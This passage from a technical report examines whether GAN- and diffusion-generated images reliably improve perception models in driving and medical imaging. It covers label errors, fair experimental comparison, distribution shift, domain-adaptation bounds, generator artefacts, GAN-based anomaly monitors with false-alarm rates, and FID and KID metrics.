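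A team can also train a separate generator for each category. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, Noriega Cedeño (2026) trained twelve generators, one for each combination of four diagnoses and three viewing planes. Each had a narrower task but only 310 to 521 real training images.

The team must set the test data aside before training either the generator or the classifier. Otherwise, the generator can reproduce test images in the classifier's training set. Noriega Cedeño found 104 training images that were pixel-for-pixel identical to images in the official test set; 97 showed the same tumour type. Even after these were removed, different images of the same patient could still have been in both sets, because the dataset had no patient identifiers to split it by. Similarly, driving data need to be split by journey, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

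With a few hundred real images, a discriminator soon memorises them and stops giving the generator useful feedback. Random shifts, zooms and changes of brightness delay this. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) reports that developers have to apply them to both real and generated images. If they altered only the real images, the discriminator would learn to associate shifts with real images, and the generator would learn to produce shifted images. Strong alterations can still appear in the generated images. Noriega Cedeño therefore allowed left–right flips for views from above and from the front but not from the side, where a flip swaps the positions of the face and the back of the head.

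### Filtering the output

Noriega Cedeño's software discarded generated images that were almost blank or that closely matched a real image or an earlier generated one. It then compared the rest with real images of the same category, using features from a standard vision network, and rejected those that lay further from the average than 97.5% of the real images did. This removed 992 of 12,239 candidates.

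A filter of this kind can discard the rare cases the team wanted along with the bad images, because both can look unusual. In Félix and colleagues' tests, filtering raised the detector's score in 7 of 18 comparisons and lowered it in 11. For the classifier that gained most in Noriega Cedeño's study, accuracy was 94.98% with filtered images and 94.91% with unfiltered ones at the same one-to-one mix. Removing broken images and duplicates is still sensible, but stricter selection may not improve the training set.

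### Where labels come from and how they go wrong

Generated images take little work to produce, largely because nobody has to label them from scratch. In image translation, each output inherits the labels of its source image, so a pedestrian's box in the day image becomes a box at the same place in the night image. The label is wrong if the generator erases, moves or transforms the object, and any object the generator adds has no label. Even a faithful translation can produce a bad training example, because a person who stands out by day may be invisible on a real night, and the detector is then trained to find something the image does not show.

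The second route starts from a label map, from which a generator produces a matching scene. *AtteConDA* (2026) describes recent diffusion systems that do this for driving scenes, including one that adds captions to obtain under-represented weather and times of day. The map is correct by definition, so errors arise where the image departs from it. The generator may render a small "person" region as a dark smudge, or put a person in a region labelled "building". In the pix2pix experiments, the segmentation network labelled generated street scenes less accurately than real ones. Both label errors and unfamiliar textures contribute to this difference, so it is a warning sign but doesn't measure the rate of label errors.

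When each class has its own generator, each generated image as a whole is labelled with its generator's class. If a glioma generator blurs the tumour away, the training set gains a healthy-looking brain labelled "glioma".

Suppose a team translates day images containing 10,000 boxed pedestrians into night images, and the generator erases 5% of the pedestrians while their boxes remain. This leaves 500 boxes around empty road. If the team adds 10,000 boxes from real images, those 500 make up only 2.5% of the labels, but the errors may be concentrated among distant pedestrians because generators tend to lose small, faint objects. If 1,000 of the translated pedestrians were distant and the generator erased 400 of them, 40% of the generated labels for distant pedestrians are wrong in night images, where the team wanted to improve detection.

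To see what this does to a detector, consider all the training patches that look like some patch $x$. Let $n_{\text{ped}}$ be the number labelled as pedestrians and $n_{\text{bg}}$ the number labelled as background. Under the usual logarithmic loss, and with each patch weighted equally, the best score for $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{n_{\text{ped}}}{n_{\text{ped}} + n_{\text{bg}}}$$

If the 400 empty patches look like 3,600 others that are correctly labelled as background, the score for such a patch is 0.1. With an alarm threshold of 0.5 the car does not react, but with a more cautious threshold of 0.05 it would brake for empty road. Missing boxes are more dangerous. If the night images contain 200 faint figures with boxes and the generator has added 300 similar figures without boxes, the best score for a faint figure is 0.4. This is below the 0.5 threshold, so the detector misses people it should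 report.

By checking 300 randomly chosen boxes, human reviewers could estimate a 5% error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Only about 30 of those boxes would mark distant pedestrians, so that group needs its own sample. The reviewers should also search each sampled image for objects without boxes.

Automatic checking can remove useful examples along with errors. Suppose a detector trained on real data confirms 75% of the 9,500 pedestrians still visible and none of the 500 erased ones. Deleting every unconfirmed box would remove the 500 errors but also 2,375 correct examples, which are the ones the detector most needs to learn from. It is better for a person to review all 2,875. Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026), in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, divided the work similarly for images that came without boxes. A detector proposed boxes, and people corrected them,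 added missing ones and removed images without a target object.

### When generated data can add anything

If a generator has learned only from the classifier's training set, its output is a function of that set and random numbers. By the data-processing inequality, the output contains no information about the world beyond what is in that set. There are three ways around this limit, each with an alternative that needs fewer resources and that the team should try.

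Pretraining brings in outside knowledge. The diffusion model that Félix and colleagues used had learned from a large image collection before they adapted it to their 200 images. The team could instead take real images from such a collection. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) cites two studies in which real images retrieved from the pretraining data matched or beat the generated ones.

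A generator can also combine known factors that were seen separately, such as pedestrians by day and rain on empty roads. This assumes that the factors combine in reality as they do in the generated images, but real rain also changes how people dress and walk. Pasting cut-out objects into other scenes makes a similar assumption and takes far less effort.

Unlabelled data are the most natural source of information for a GAN. Unpaired day-to-night translation needs night images but no bounding boxes on them, so a team with labelled day images and many unlabelled night recordings gains real information about how night looks. The alternative is to label some of those recordings.

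Kua and Song studied the case with none of these sources. They trained four kinds of generator, none of them a GAN, on six image datasets and added the output to the training sets of four classifiers. Gains were still possible, because a classifier does not extract everything its data contain, but they had a ceiling. If $R_{\text{real}}$ is the error rate after training on real data alone, $R_{\text{mix}}$ the rate after adding generated data, and $R^*$ the lowest rate that this type of classifier can reach, then $R_{\text{mix}} \ge R^*$ and so

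$$R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{mix}} \le R_{\text{real}} - R^*$$

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the weakest classifier's accuracy rose from 41.9% to 66.4% with eight generated images for each real one. The strongest classifier, which scored 76.7% on real data alone, changed by less than 1.5 percentage points with any of the three better generators. It also beat every other classifier at every tested amount of generated data, so changing the network improved accuracy more than adding images did.

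### Two early experiments

Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues (2018) reported the field's best-known success in *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance*. They had CT images of 182 liver lesions: 53 cysts, 64 metastases and 65 haemangiomas, which are benign tumours of blood vessels. They divided the patients into three groups and tested on each in turn after training on the other two, with a separate GAN for each lesion type. Accuracy was 57% without augmentation, 78.6% with rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled copies, and 85.7% with GAN images added to those copies.

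The last step raised the number of lesions classified correctly from 143 to 156. The number of metastases misclassified as benign fell from 20 to 12, which would matter to patients. But an accuracy of 78.6% on 182 lesions has a 95% margin of error of about six points either way. Frid-Adar and colleagues also chose the best of six amounts of generated data using the same lesions on which they reported accuracy, so the result, though encouraging, probably overstates the gain. The larger improvement, from 57% to 78.6%, came from ordinary augmentation.

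A harder test is to train on generated images alone. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) applies this test to ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes. Ravuri and Vinyals replaced every training photograph with an image of the same class from BigGAN-deep, one of the best GANs at the time, and trained a standard classifier on the replacements. On real photographs, the classifier's top prediction was correct 42.65% of the time, compared with 73.09% after training on real images. The correct class was among its top five predictions 65.92% of the time, compared with 91.47%.

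Accuracy was zero for four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula). Neither the average score nor a glance at the images, which were close to photorealistic, would have revealed this. Adding BigGAN images to the full real set raised five-guess accuracy by at most about 0.2 points, and only when the GAN drew from a narrow range of random inputs, which makes images cleaner but more alike. Adding more varied BigGAN images lowered accuracy.

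### What the 2026 comparisons found

Newer generators have improved image quality more reliably than classifier performance. Marian and colleagues tested six GAN, diffusion and hybrid models with the detector YOLOv11, adding generated images equal to 10% to 150% of the number of real ones. For pedestrians in European street scenes, mAP rose by up to 7.6% in relative terms, but this was the best result from 42 combinations, most of which they ran once. Gains were marginal for traffic signs, where the detector already performed near its ceiling, and for detectors that started from pretrained weights, as most practical ones do.

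In Félix and colleagues' final tests, adding generated images to the training data raised mAP on four datasets and lowered it on two. It rose from 21.4% to 31.6% on MRI scans but fell from 44.8% to 42.0% on road traffic, where every amount of generated data they tried had also lowered the validation score. Industrial inspection partly motivated the work, but none of the six datasets covers it.

*Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) compares its diffusion images with a simple baseline that many studies omit, pasting signs into images. For rare signs, adding the diffusion images gave better results than real data alone at every amount of real data tried. The diffusion images also clearly beat pasting in one of the four settings, but pasting was better for small signs in two. The test set held only 84 rare signs, with between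 1 and 13 in each class.

In brain imaging, tests of GAN-generated training data have produced a null result and a small gain. The null result comes from *Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?* (Khan and Aslam, 2026), which added 500 images from a simple GAN to 1,400 real ones in each of four classes. Accuracy was 96% with and without the added images. However, the number of gliomas that the classifier called "no tumour" rose from 18 to 28 out of 400, while the number it confused with another tumour type fell from 39 to 31. Missing a tumour would harm a patient more than mistaking its type. Each condition was run only once, so the shift could be chance, but safety reviewers should ask about it.

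Noriega Cedeño's study used ten random seeds and three classifiers. The GAN images did not help a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A small convolutional network improved on average, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A pretrained network that combines convolutions with attention gained about one percentage point, roughly ten of the 1,000 test images, and this gain remained significant after correction. By a standard measure of coverage, even the best of the twelve generators reproduced less than 9% of the variety in its real images. The study did not test conventional augmentation in place of the GAN images, so it does not show whether they justified the 162 hours of computing needed to train the generators.

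### Mixing the data and comparing fairly

The ratio of generated to real data needs to be tuned separately, since adding more generated data does not always help. Félix and colleagues tested three amounts, and the one that performed best in validation differed between datasets. Generated data can also change the class proportions in the training set. Kua and Song added equal numbers of generated images of each skin-lesion type to a dataset in which one type makes up 67% of cases, and several classifiers lost accuracy. Conventional images added in the same proportions mostly helped, so the change in class balance alone does not explain the losses. The team should still compute class weights from the real data, as Noriega Cedeño did, and choose the ratio using real validation images.

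A fair comparison then needs at least the first three of these training sets. Mukherjee and colleagues used a similar design in their night and snow experiments, adding a comparison with real images of the missing condition.

| Training set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Real data only | Starting point |
| Real data plus conventionally altered copies | Benefit available without a generator |
| Real data plus generated images | Benefit of the generator |
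| Real data plus new real images of the gap, if available | Value of generated images relative to real ones |

All of them need equal training effort. Networks usually train for a fixed number of passes through the data, so doubling the data doubles the number of weight updates, and the extra updates alone can raise accuracy. Adding eight generated images per real one means nine times as many updates. When Kua and Song gave conventional augmentation the same number of added images and updates, it achieved most of the largest gains. Tuning effort should be equal too. If the team tries six ratios for the GAN images, it should try six settings for the conventional ones, and use the test set only after choosing among them.

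Several random seeds are necessary because training varies from run to run. On one of Félix and colleagues' datasets, generated images raised mAP by 3.1 points, but the scores of the three augmented runs had a standard deviation of 18.9. Both the generator and the detector need repeated training, since a second run of the generator might collapse differently. A reasonable minimum is three generators with three detector runs each.

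Finally, the team should report results on real images only, separately for each class and rare condition, with the number of cases in each. If a detector finds half of 84 rare signs, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points, so a five-point improvement on such a set does not show that the detector has improved.

### What a gain means for safety

A safety case cannot directly use even a real gain from a fair comparison, because the safety claim is about the detector's absolute performance. A detector that goes from missing 12% of night pedestrians to missing 9% still fails a requirement to miss no more than 1%. mAP also averages over many alarm thresholds, while the vehicle uses only one. The team has to report misses and false alarms at that threshold and check that performance has not become worse in other conditions.

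If the finished detector meets its requirement on enough independent real images, it matters little whether the generated training images were faithful. But an improvement on those real images is very weak evidence that the detector can handle conditions they don't include, because the network may have learned the generator's artefacts instead of the conditions themselves.

Conditions with too few real images for training also have too few for testing, so the team has to choose how to divide them. BDD, for example, has 130 fog images. Suppose that each shows one pedestrian and that the images are independent. If the team keeps them all for testing and the detector misses nobody, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. If half go to the generator and the detector again misses nobody, it could be as high as 4.5%. When real images are this scarce, testing should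 usually take priority.

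## Handling distribution shift with and because of GANs

Distribution shift can make a detector fail in use even after it has met its requirement on real test images. GANs can counter some shifts, for instance by translating images from a new condition into a familiar one. But a generator's output also differs from real data, so using it can introduce further shifts that the team also has to test for.

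### Three kinds of shift

Suppose the operator of the driverless shuttle replaces its camera with one that produces cooler colours and sharper edges. This causes covariate shift, in which every image looks different, but the street has as many pedestrians as before and a person would label each scene the same way.

A change in the frequency of objects is harder to notice. If a school opens beside the route, the share of kerbside image patches that show a pedestrian might rise from 2% to 10%. Each pedestrian looks the same as before, but the detector's scores are now too low. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a pedestrian rise by a factor of (0.10/0.90)/(0.02/0.98), or about 5.4, so a patch that was correctly scored at 0.20 should now score 0.58. The detector still scores it at 0.20 and, with an alarm threshold of 0.5, raises no alarm.

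The relation between the input and the correct answer can change too. Some software estimates a pedestrian's distance from the image row where the feet touch the road. On flat ground, the distance for a given row is proportional to the camera's height. If the operator lowers the camera from 1.5 to 1.2 metres without changing its tilt, a row that corresponded to 30 metres now corresponds to 24, and the software places the pedestrian six metres too far away.

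Image translation can address the change in appearance by giving the old, labelled images the look of the new camera, so that the team can retrain the detector on them. It does not correct a change in how often an object appears, and a GAN trained on collections with different proportions of an object may add or remove that object. Recalculating the scores with the new proportions is safer and takes less work. Translation also cannot repair the distance estimates, because neither collection of images contains the true distances. The team has to recalibrate the software or collect new labels. It also needs new labels for content that the old images lack, such as electric scooters. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, would class such new content as a semantic shift.

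### What matching two domains can guarantee

Translation is one form of domain adaptation, which uses labelled data from one domain (the source) and unlabelled data from another (the target) to build a classifier for the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error of such a classifier:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

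Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source and the target, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers that training can choose from. The divergence $d$ is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees in the source and how often it disagrees in the target. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. A source error of 4%, a half-divergence of 5% and a $\lambda$ of 3% would limit the target error to 12%.

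To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. In the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most half the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

The bound's numerical value is rarely useful in a safety case. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample requires a correction that depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. With a VC dimension of 1,000, which is small for a neural network, and 10,000 unlabelled images from each domain, the correction alone is about 5.6, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is more useful as a list of the terms the team has to show are small. Training lowers the source error, and translation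 lowers the divergence. Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without labelled target data, and matching the two domains can increase it.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with points on a line. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½ and 0 above it. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, is right in both domains, so $\lambda = 0$.

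Moving the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no discriminator could separate them. But the point 0.7 came either from −0.3 in the source, where the correct label is 1, or from 1.7 in the target, where it is 0. Every classifier is therefore wrong about this point, and likewise every other point, in exactly one domain. The two error rates always add up to 1, so a classifier that makes no source errors gets every target input wrong. A night-to-day generator that swapped red and green traffic lights would cause the same failure in a traffic-light classifier trained on day images.

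Unequal class frequencies cause a milder version of this failure. If the match between domains is perfect, the classifier must report pedestrians equally often in both. If 10% of source patches and 50% of target patches show a pedestrian, its error rates on the two domains must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues proved a looser lower limit, about 7% in this example, that also covers imperfect matches and methods that apply a different transformation to each domain.

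They also trained networks to recognise digits in one dataset while using a discriminator to push the networks' internal features for a second dataset towards those for the first. Accuracy on the second dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, although accuracy on the first kept rising. A team that monitors only accuracy on the first dataset would therefore train for too long.

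With a few hundred labelled target images, the team can check for this by training one detector on labelled images from both domains, after translation, and adding its error rates on held-out images from each domain. Since $\lambda$ is the lowest possible sum, this sum is a rough upper estimate of it. The team can also use the same labels to measure the target error directly, which is better evidence for a safety case than any bound.

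### Rare cases that disappear or become easy

A generator can drop rare cases through mode collapse, or it can produce only easy versions of them. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) describes a test for the second problem, which used classifiers trained on real data and about 50 hand-picked good images from each generation method. All the classifiers recognised more of the generated images than of matched real ones, which suggests that the generators were producing textbook cases. The comparison left out StyleGAN, a GAN, because of problems with memorised or failed images, but the test works for any generator. For example, if a detector trained on real data finds 95% of generated cyclists and 80% of real ones, the generated cyclists are too easy.

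Counting generated images by class and condition shows which cases are missing, and results for each class show the effect. In *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026), a study of recognizing rare diseases from photographs of faces, generated images raised overall accuracy, but accuracy for some diseases fell. The experiments could not establish whether the images, the training procedure or chance caused those declines.

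This shift matters most when real data are scarce. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) reports that adding 40,000 generated image slices to 500 real ones made a disease classifier worse. A classifier trained on the mixture outperformed one trained on the full real set only once the mixture contained about 20,000 real slices. Generating thousands of images may therefore not help a team that has only a few hundred real ones.

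### Artefacts that become shortcuts

Most image generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it several times. One common method inserts a zero between neighbouring values and then applies a convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. A uniform row of brightness 100 becomes 100, 0, 100, 0 after the zeros are inserted. Weights of ½, 1 and ½ restore a uniform 100, but if training leaves the middle weight at 1.02, the row becomes 102, 100, 102, 100. A viewer would not notice this ripple, but a network can learn to detect it because it repeats across the image. The other usual method interpolates between values before the convolution. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), it can also leave traces in an image's frequency spectrum, which describes the strength of the image's coarse and fine patterns.

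Such traces are dangerous when they predict the label. In *Synthetic Simplicity*, Raja Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish two ultrasound views of the heart, with 400 images of each. When every two-chamber image was real and every four-chamber image was generated, the network classified almost none of the real four-chamber images correctly, because it had learned to separate real images from generated ones. Accuracy was consistent when each class had roughly equal shares of real and generated images. The generator was a diffusion model, so replacing a GAN with one does not remove the risk.

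A similar problem can arise when a team generates images only for its rarest class. If most night pedestrians in the training set are generated and most empty night roads are real, the detector can learn to associate the ripple with pedestrians. The team should pass the same proportion of each kind of scene through the generator. To test for the shortcut, it can compare the detector's results on real and generated images, with and without pedestrians. A detector that relies on the ripple will raise more false alarms on generated empty roads than on real ones, and miss more pedestrians in real images than in generated ones.

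A separate classifier can show whether there is an artefact to exploit. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) describes one trained on the logarithm of each image's frequency spectrum to separate real from generated images. Looking for the well-known grid pattern by eye is less reliable, since *Towards the Detection of AI-Synthesized Human Face Images* (2024) found no grid in its GAN-generated faces, although two of the generators left high-frequency noise. Developers can reduce the problem during training, for example by adding a second discriminator that receives the spectra, as in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation* (2020). The four-group test is still necessary because a detector might use cues other than the spectrum.

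In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu and Zhmoginov (2017) found that CycleGAN can hide features of the source image in its output as a faint high-frequency signal. When the source is a label map, that signal can encode the labels. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes this in generated microscope images of cell nuclei meant for training segmentation networks. A network trained on such images could learn to read the hidden labels as a shortcut, but no real image contains them. To check for this, the team can add invisibly weak noise to the translated image before passing it to the return generator. If the restored source is then badly degraded, the translated image probably contained a hidden copy of the source.

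### Lost sensor noise and ageing generators

A day image darkened to look like night has less noise than a real night image. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies by about the square root of its average, so a pixel that receives 10,000 photons by day varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that receives 100 at night varies by about 10, or 10%. Darkening the day image a hundredfold also divides its noise by a hundred, so the noise stays at 1%. A GAN could learn to add the missing noise, but *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) found that bilinear interpolation inside a generator biases it towards images with little high-frequency content. A detector trained on images with too little noise may mistake real noise for objects, or miss faint objects in it.

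The team can reveal the loss by measuring the variation within flat areas, such as walls or road surface, at several brightness levels and comparing real night images with generated ones. If these areas vary too little in the generated images, the team can add noise that matches measurements from the camera.

A generator also ages. It continues to produce the vehicles, street lamps and camera characteristics of its training data after the real ones have changed. Ben-David and colleagues provide the basis for a test that needs no labels of objects. The team trains a classifier to separate recent real images from the real images that the generator learned from, and then measures the shares of held-out old and new images that it misclassifies, $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$:

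$$\hat{d} = 2\,(1 - e_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{new}})$$

Errors of 45% and 47% give 0.16, which is close to no difference. Errors of 20% and 30% a year later give 1.0, halfway to the maximum of 2. Comparing recent images with the generator's output instead would not separate ageing from artefacts present from the start. The team should compare images from the same season, and label a sample of recent ones to check whether the detector has become worse.

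### Using a GAN to detect unusual inputs

If a generator has learned only normal images, it should be unable to reproduce an unusual one closely. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, used this idea to find disease in retinal scans. Their method, AnoGAN, trained a GAN on one million small patches from scans of healthy people. For each new patch $x$, software starts with a random vector $z$ and adjusts it over 500 steps, with both networks fixed, to make the generator's output resemble $x$. The anomaly score is the mismatch that remains at the final vector $z^*$:

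$$A(x) = 0.9\,\|x - G(z^*)\|_1 + 0.1\,\|f(x) - f(G(z^*))\|_1$$

The first term adds up the differences between pixels. The second compares $f$, the values in an intermediate layer of the discriminator, so the score also reflects texture and structure. On 8,192 test patches, AnoGAN's AUC was 0.89, which means a random diseased patch scored higher than a random healthy one 89% of the time. The discriminator's own output reached an AUC of only 0.72, which is consistent with it not having been trained to recognise unfamiliar images.

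Five hundred steps per patch are too slow for a video camera. A later version, f-AnoGAN, trains an encoder $E$ to estimate the vector in one pass, after training of the GAN is complete. As *Anomaly Detection and Automatic Labeling for Solar Cell Quality Inspection* sets out, the score becomes

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\|x - G(E(x))\|^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n_f}\|f(x) - f(G(E(x)))\|^2$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $n_f$ the number of discriminator features and $\kappa$ a weight. For a defective solar cell, the generator produces a defect-free version, and the pixels that differ most mark the defect.

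Both versions work only if the generator reproduces normal images well and unusual ones badly. If it can also reproduce a mattress lying on the road, the mismatch is small and the monitor misses the mattress. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case among autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then restore it. One that largely copied its input detected only 25 of 171 brain abnormalities.

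A generator that is too narrow causes false alarms on normal images that it cannot reproduce. AnoGAN failed on normal patches that showed the edge of the inspected region, and *Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning based Image Completion* (2018) left those patches out of AnoGAN's results. A monitor in a vehicle cannot leave out difficult images. Raising the threshold to silence such alarms would also hide real anomalies. The team can test for missed anomalies by inserting known objects into real images and measuring the mismatch there, and for false alarms by measuring the mismatch on unaltered images in each normal condition, including tunnels and rain.

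### Thresholds and false alarms per hour

Schlegl and colleagues reported results at the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, a rule known as Youden's index. At that threshold, AnoGAN detected 73% of the diseased patches and passed 89.3% of the healthy ones. This rule gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, however rare anomalies are. In *AutoQC-Bench*, Pan, Sonneck and colleagues (2025) instead chose the threshold that best separated normal from known abnormal validation images. That threshold may not suit kinds of anomaly missing from the validation set. For a vehicle, it is better to start from the number of false alarms the operator can tolerate.

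A camera at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If a monitor wrongly flagged 10.7% of normal frames, as AnoGAN did with healthy patches, it would flag about 11,600 an hour. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% would still produce 5,400 false alarms an hour. To average one false alarm an hour, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 0.001% of frames.

Requiring five flagged frames in a row may not reduce false alarms, because real frames are not independent. If they were, and the monitor flagged 5% of them, five in a row would occur by chance about once in 30 hours, and the rule would delay an alarm by a sixth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres. But if a wet reflection triggers the monitor for two seconds at a time, the 5,400 flagged frames form 90 episodes, and the five-frame rule removes none of them. The team therefore has to count alarm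 episodes on continuous recordings.

More refined methods add up evidence over time and raise an alarm when the total crosses a limit. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes one such method. It took 8.2 steps on average to detect a change when given the distribution of the data after the change, and 12.4 steps when not, while the false-alarm rate stayed stable.

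Like mAP, AUC averages over all thresholds, so *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) also reports the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. In one of its nine test conditions, the monitor with the fewest false alarms had a lower AUC than another monitor.

### How GAN monitors compare with newer ones

Newer generators have outperformed f-AnoGAN on several medical benchmarks. In Bercea and colleagues' tests, f-AnoGAN found 99 of the 171 brain abnormalities, while AutoDDPM, a diffusion model that redraws only the suspicious regions, found 159. Pan and colleagues also obtained their best results on faulty microscope images with diffusion models. But diffusion models are not always better. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection using Bayesian flow networks* (2025), f-AnoGAN and the diffusion model AnoDDPM were the two weakest methods for finding anomalies in brain PET scans.

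Other monitors need no generator. PatchCore stores features of normal image patches from a pretrained network and measures how far a new patch lies from the nearest stored one. On VisA, a benchmark of industrial photographs, *Anomagic* (2025) lists an image-level AUC of 95.1% for PatchCore and 98.9% for a newer method, Dinomaly. *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for PatchCore, even with recent features, on the harder task of locating abnormal pixels in ultrasound scans. Near-perfect results on factory images are therefore weak evidence of how a monitor will perform in a hospital or on a road. Dario and colleagues offer a simpler baseline for cameras, which a GAN must beat to be worth its computing time. Their monitor checks whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount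 of edges fall within the range of the training images.

Generative models do have one practical advantage, because they show where an image looks wrong. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* suggests using a feature-based monitor to flag a failure and a generative model to locate its likely cause.

Perception can succeed on unusual images and fail on ordinary ones. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained a monitor to predict when a detector would miss a person. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision network, and its threshold allows false alarms on 5% of safe validation images. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people across all images and 84.5% in the images the monitor accepted. With three monitors designed to flag unusual inputs,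 the latter figure was about 65%. Most of the new monitor's advantage disappeared under distribution shift. On drawings, paintings, bad weather and other shifted images, the detector found an average of 34.2% of people in the images it accepted, compared with 32.8% for the best of the other three.

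## Measuring whether generated data can stand in for real data

A team that wants to train or test on generated images needs to know how well the whole set represents the real data, which a runtime monitor can't show because it checks one input at a time. The set needs both fidelity (how closely individual items resemble real ones in the respects that matter to the task) and coverage (how much of the variety in real data the generated data include). For example, ten thousand flawless images of the same dry, well-lit street would have high fidelity but almost no coverage.

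General measures compare real and generated images directly, regardless of which system will use them. Task-specific measures test a particular perception system on both kinds of image and compare its performance. General measures take fewer resources and are far more common, but they support much weaker safety claims.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

The best-known general measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Software passes every real and generated image through Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and records 2,048 feature values from one of its last layers. It then computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these features for each set, and measures the distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances:

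$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}}\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{real}} + \Sigma_{\text{gen}} - 2(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows when the average image differs, and the second grows when the features vary or correlate differently. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations, and a lower value is better.

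Two sets of images can have an FID of zero and still have different distributions, because real features are not normally distributed. Suppose one feature is 0 in 98% of real images, +5 in 1% and −5 in another 1%. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.5. A generator that produces only +0.71 and −0.71, equally often, has the same mean and variance, so the FID is zero. But it produces none of the values in the real data, including the two rare ones.

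FID also needs many images. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and researchers usually compute FID from 50,000 images. The 130 fog images in BDD, the driving dataset, can determine the covariance in at most 129 of the 2,048 dimensions, so an FID for fog alone would mean very little. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is better suited to small samples. It uses a similarity function $k$ on the features, and compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between them:

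$$\mathrm{KID} = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are features of different real images, and $y$ and $y'$ are features of different generated images. KID does not assume that the features are normally distributed. With smaller samples, its estimate becomes noisier but does not increase on average.

Neither number has a threshold for "good enough". *Unsupervised anomaly detection with generative adversarial networks in mammography* reports an FID of 4.4 for mammograms from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN. Under magnification, their breast tissue still showed noise-like patterns not found in real mammograms. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) gives FIDs of 22 and 43 for two other synthetic sets. Both scores are within the 10 to 50 range usually reported for such images, but some of the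 images contained artefacts, and neither set matched the real images in its distribution of breast area. A histogram of breast area is less general than FID, but a doctor can interpret the difference.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

FID combines fidelity and coverage in one number, so a poor score does not show which of them is at fault. Four other measures separate them by looking at neighbours in feature space. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the features of the real images and $y_1,\dots,y_M$ those of the generated ones. Draw a ball $B_k(x_i)$ around each real point, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and a ball $B_k(y_j)$ around each generated point in the same way. Then

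$$\begin{aligned}
\text{precision} &= \text{share of generated points inside at least one real ball}\\
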